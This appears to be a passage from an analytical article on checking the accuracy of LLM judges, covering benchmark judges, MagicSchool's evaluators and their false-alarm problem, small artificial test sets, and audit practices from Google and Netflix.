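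Okumura acknowledges most of these limits and treats the kappa as only one piece of supporting evidence. The same 50 labels would have been more useful if the sample had included six or seven answers from each of the eight combinations of model and prompt. A second rater would have shown whether another expert reads the rubric the same way.

HealthBench used many physicians, but OpenAI tested the judge on only 34 of the benchmark's more than 48,000 criteria. Those 34 recur across many conversations, while physicians wrote most of the rest for one conversation each. The judge may do better or worse on these, since some require a specific fact and others require clinical judgement.

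Agent-ValueBench's 100 runs, from a study of more than 60,000, are also spread thinly, with fewer than four for each of its 28 value systems and about seven for each of the 14 models. This is enough for an overall estimate but not to find a model or value on which the judge does badly. Because psychologists also proofread the rubrics and rewrote unsound items, their agreement with the judge is evidence that the judge applies the rubrics as intended, but it can't establish that the rubrics capture values such as loyalty.

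PaperBench includes a separate benchmark for its judge's accuracy. People graded attempts to reproduce five papers, requirement by requirement, and OpenAI compared several judge models against these labels before choosing o3-mini. The reported F1 of .83 is somewhat optimistic because the same labels were used to choose the judge and to measure its accuracy. The judge's errors on requirements from the same paper are also probably related, so five papers is a small sample.

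GPT-4.1 and o3-mini are old by late 2026, and their accuracy figures don't apply to newer judges. But OpenAI published the human labels for both benchmarks, so a team that replaces the judge can repeat the check before comparing new scores with old ones.

### When real failures are rare

Nearly everything a judge evaluates in daily use is acceptable, which creates a problem that these benchmarks mostly avoid. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how MagicSchool, a company whose AI tools serve millions of teachers, dealt with this. MagicSchool runs 21 judges, which it calls evaluators. Each checks for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student's crisis, praising poor work or cutting off a reply. A flag goes to an analyst, who decides whether the product needs to change, but it doesn't block the reply.

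Most flags wasted the analysts' time. When a second LLM judge re-examined 140,000 flags from a six-month period, it disagreed with 94% of them. In one incident, a vendor's upgrade of a judge model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, although the replies had not gotten worse.

Even an accurate judge produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 replies contain a failure, and the judge catches 95% of them but also flags 1% of the good replies. It flags 95 failures and 999 good replies, so its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is only 9%. To reach 50%, it would have to flag fewer than one good reply in a thousand. The correction for specificity can fix the estimated failure rate, but it doesn't identify which flags are correct.

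MagicSchool made three changes:

- **Repeated runs:** 16 of the 21 evaluators now flag a reply only if the same judge fails it in three, four or five runs out of as many. A panel stops as soon as one run passes the reply, which keeps the cost low.
- **Choice of judge:** the team picked a model for each evaluator. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was often best for tone and teaching quality, and GPT-5.4 for mathematics and structure.
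- **Softer rubrics:** many rubrics now require a failure to be unambiguous or to dominate the reply. The old rubric for flattery could fail a reply for three phrases of praise, even if the reply also corrected the student's mistakes. The new one requires at least five, and the praise must visibly displace the teaching.

Requiring unanimity removes random false alarms quickly, but it also misses real failures. Suppose a single run flags a certain good reply 30% of the time and a certain bad reply 90% of the time. If the runs are independent, three runs will all flag the good reply 2.7% of the time and the bad one 73% of the time. With five runs, these rates fall to 0.2% and 59%.

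Repetition doesn't help when the judge misreads a reply in the same way every time. For three of the evaluators concerned with safety, bias and factual errors, running the judge three times instead of once reduced the flags by only about 40%, so the judge repeated most of its flags. MagicSchool's records suggest that the new rubrics had a larger effect than the panels, but the team didn't test each change separately.

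Rohlfs and colleagues measured the combined effect by running the old and new versions on 2,482 artificial requests with replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5, then auditing the flags.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Confirmed failures | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |

In the two audits, people read all 88 new flags, but fixed rules dismissed some of the old ones, perhaps including real failures. This difference can't explain much of the improvement, because even if the old flags had contained all 43 confirmed failures, their precision would have been only 1.1%. A bigger concern is that the team used the same 2,482 requests to choose the new versions, so precision on fresh requests could be lower.

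The average also hides large differences between evaluators. The two that look for malformed and truncated replies produced 30 flags, all of them correct. The other 19 produced 58 flags, of which 13 were correct, a precision of 22%. The 49% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a flag for unsafe or unhelpful teaching is right. (Rohlfs and colleagues describe 20 flags for incomplete replies as false in one place and as confirmed in another. The total of 43 is possible only if most of them were false.)

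Softer rubrics also change what counts as a failure. The evaluator for shallow answers went from flagging 54.7% of replies to 0.1%. Some of the replies it no longer flags may still be mildly shallow, but the team has decided not to act on them. This is a reasonable use of analysts' time, as long as nobody reads the new rate as the share of replies that are shallow.

### What a set of obvious failures can prove

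A judge can have high precision just because it rarely flags anything. To guard against this, MagicSchool created 570 artificial replies with severe failures, 12 to 79 per evaluator. In one, a student writing an essay mentions thoughts of self-harm and the reply comments only on the essay. The new versions of the evaluators caught all 570, while the old ones caught 73% to 100%, depending on the evaluator.

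Such a set is good at detecting when a rubric has become too lenient. The team rejected one candidate rubric for student safety because it passed a reply that answered an academic question but ignored the student's obvious distress. Such failures are too rare in real replies for a random sample to include enough of them to test a rubric this way.

The set can't be used to estimate what share of real failures the judges catch. The team dropped every borderline case, so catching all 570 is weak evidence that the judges would catch a reply that acknowledges a student's distress but gives poor advice. The team also kept only cases that several LLM judges had recognized as failures, which tends to exclude the failures that LLM judges miss. For an evaluator with only 12 cases, a perfect result is compatible with a true capture rate as low as 73.5%, even for failures as obvious as these.

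Estimating how many failures the judges missed requires people to label many of the replies that the judges passed. If people read 300 randomly chosen passes and found no failures, the true failure rate among all passes could still be as high as 1.2%. A team can use its labels more efficiently by sampling heavily from the replies on which the runs disagreed, then weighting the results. MagicSchool records these split verdicts separately. It also investigates problems that users report, which can reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to include in an artificial set.

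Rohlfs and colleagues say that requiring unanimity would be wrong for a system that decides in real time what students see. A missed failure there reaches a student directly, while a false alarm may only delay a reply.

Five more evaluators, which checked replies against all the instructions in a conversation, never became precise enough to use. Their best versions still flagged 2% to 21% of the test replies. The team now prefers to build a separate evaluator for each important instruction.

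Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) give another reason to do so in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*. They found that judges are more lenient about a rule when it is part of a longer list. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that a reply encouraging a parent to give a 10-year-old melatonin broke a rule against regulated advice, but found no violation when it checked the same reply against a full set of rules. Such inconsistencies increased with the number of rules for every model they tested. A broad judge can therefore raise too many false alarms and still miss violations that a narrow one would catch.

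### Google's guidance compared with these cases

In October 2026, Google published a method for auditing LLM judges. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes its three parts: scoring the same output repeatedly, measuring agreement with human experts through a statistic that corrects for chance, and using several judges.

MagicSchool repeats its scoring to reach a verdict, not to measure stability. Because a panel stops as soon as one run passes the reply, the team can't tell what results the remaining runs would have given. Measuring stability would require completing every run on at least a sample of replies. Google treats large swings in scores as a sign of an ambiguous rubric, though some variation may come from the judge's temperature setting.

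Google warns that a lenient judge can look accurate against human labels when most of the test items are good. Okumura's kappa and HealthBench's macro F1 address this problem, but Agent-ValueBench's agreement percentage and Prophet Arena's within-one-point figure don't. MagicSchool's audit of flagged replies can reveal false alarms but not leniency, because a lenient judge's mistakes are among the replies it doesn't flag.

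Google advises giving each criterion to a separate evaluator, as MagicSchool does, and having at least two different models score the same output. MagicSchool considered mixing models within a panel but decided the extra complexity wasn't worth the gain. Google also suggests that comparing the models' scores can reveal a decline in quality without immediate human review. Such a comparison would probably have exposed the sudden fall in MagicSchool's factual accuracy scores, because only one judge had changed. It wouldn't reveal errors that both models share, which Rao and Callison-Burch found to be common.

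Google's Chrome for Developers guide *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* suggests testing a judge on, for example, 10 outputs that should pass and 20 that should fail, with both obvious and subtle failures. MagicSchool's set of severe failures has no subtle ones. A judge that catches all 20 failures in a test like Google's could still miss up to 17% of similar failures.

Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* recommends a kappa of at least .61 between the human experts. With only 30 outputs, the margin of error at that value is about .30, so the true agreement could be anywhere from weak to excellent. A set this small is useful for finding a bad judge but not for proving that a judge is good.

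Netflix continues to check its judge after launch. FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), a summary of a post on Netflix's technology blog, describes a judge that decides whether AI-written explanations of film and series recommendations are good enough to show. During a test of about a month, the system handled hundreds of thousands of explanations a week. People score about 300 explanations each week, and the team retunes the judge if its verdicts drift from the human scores.

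Netflix also uses another model to compare the judge's explanation for rejecting a text with the reasons human raters wrote, because a judge can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason and then fail on the next case. When the judge makes mistakes, a model proposes changes to the rubric, which a person must approve before they take effect.
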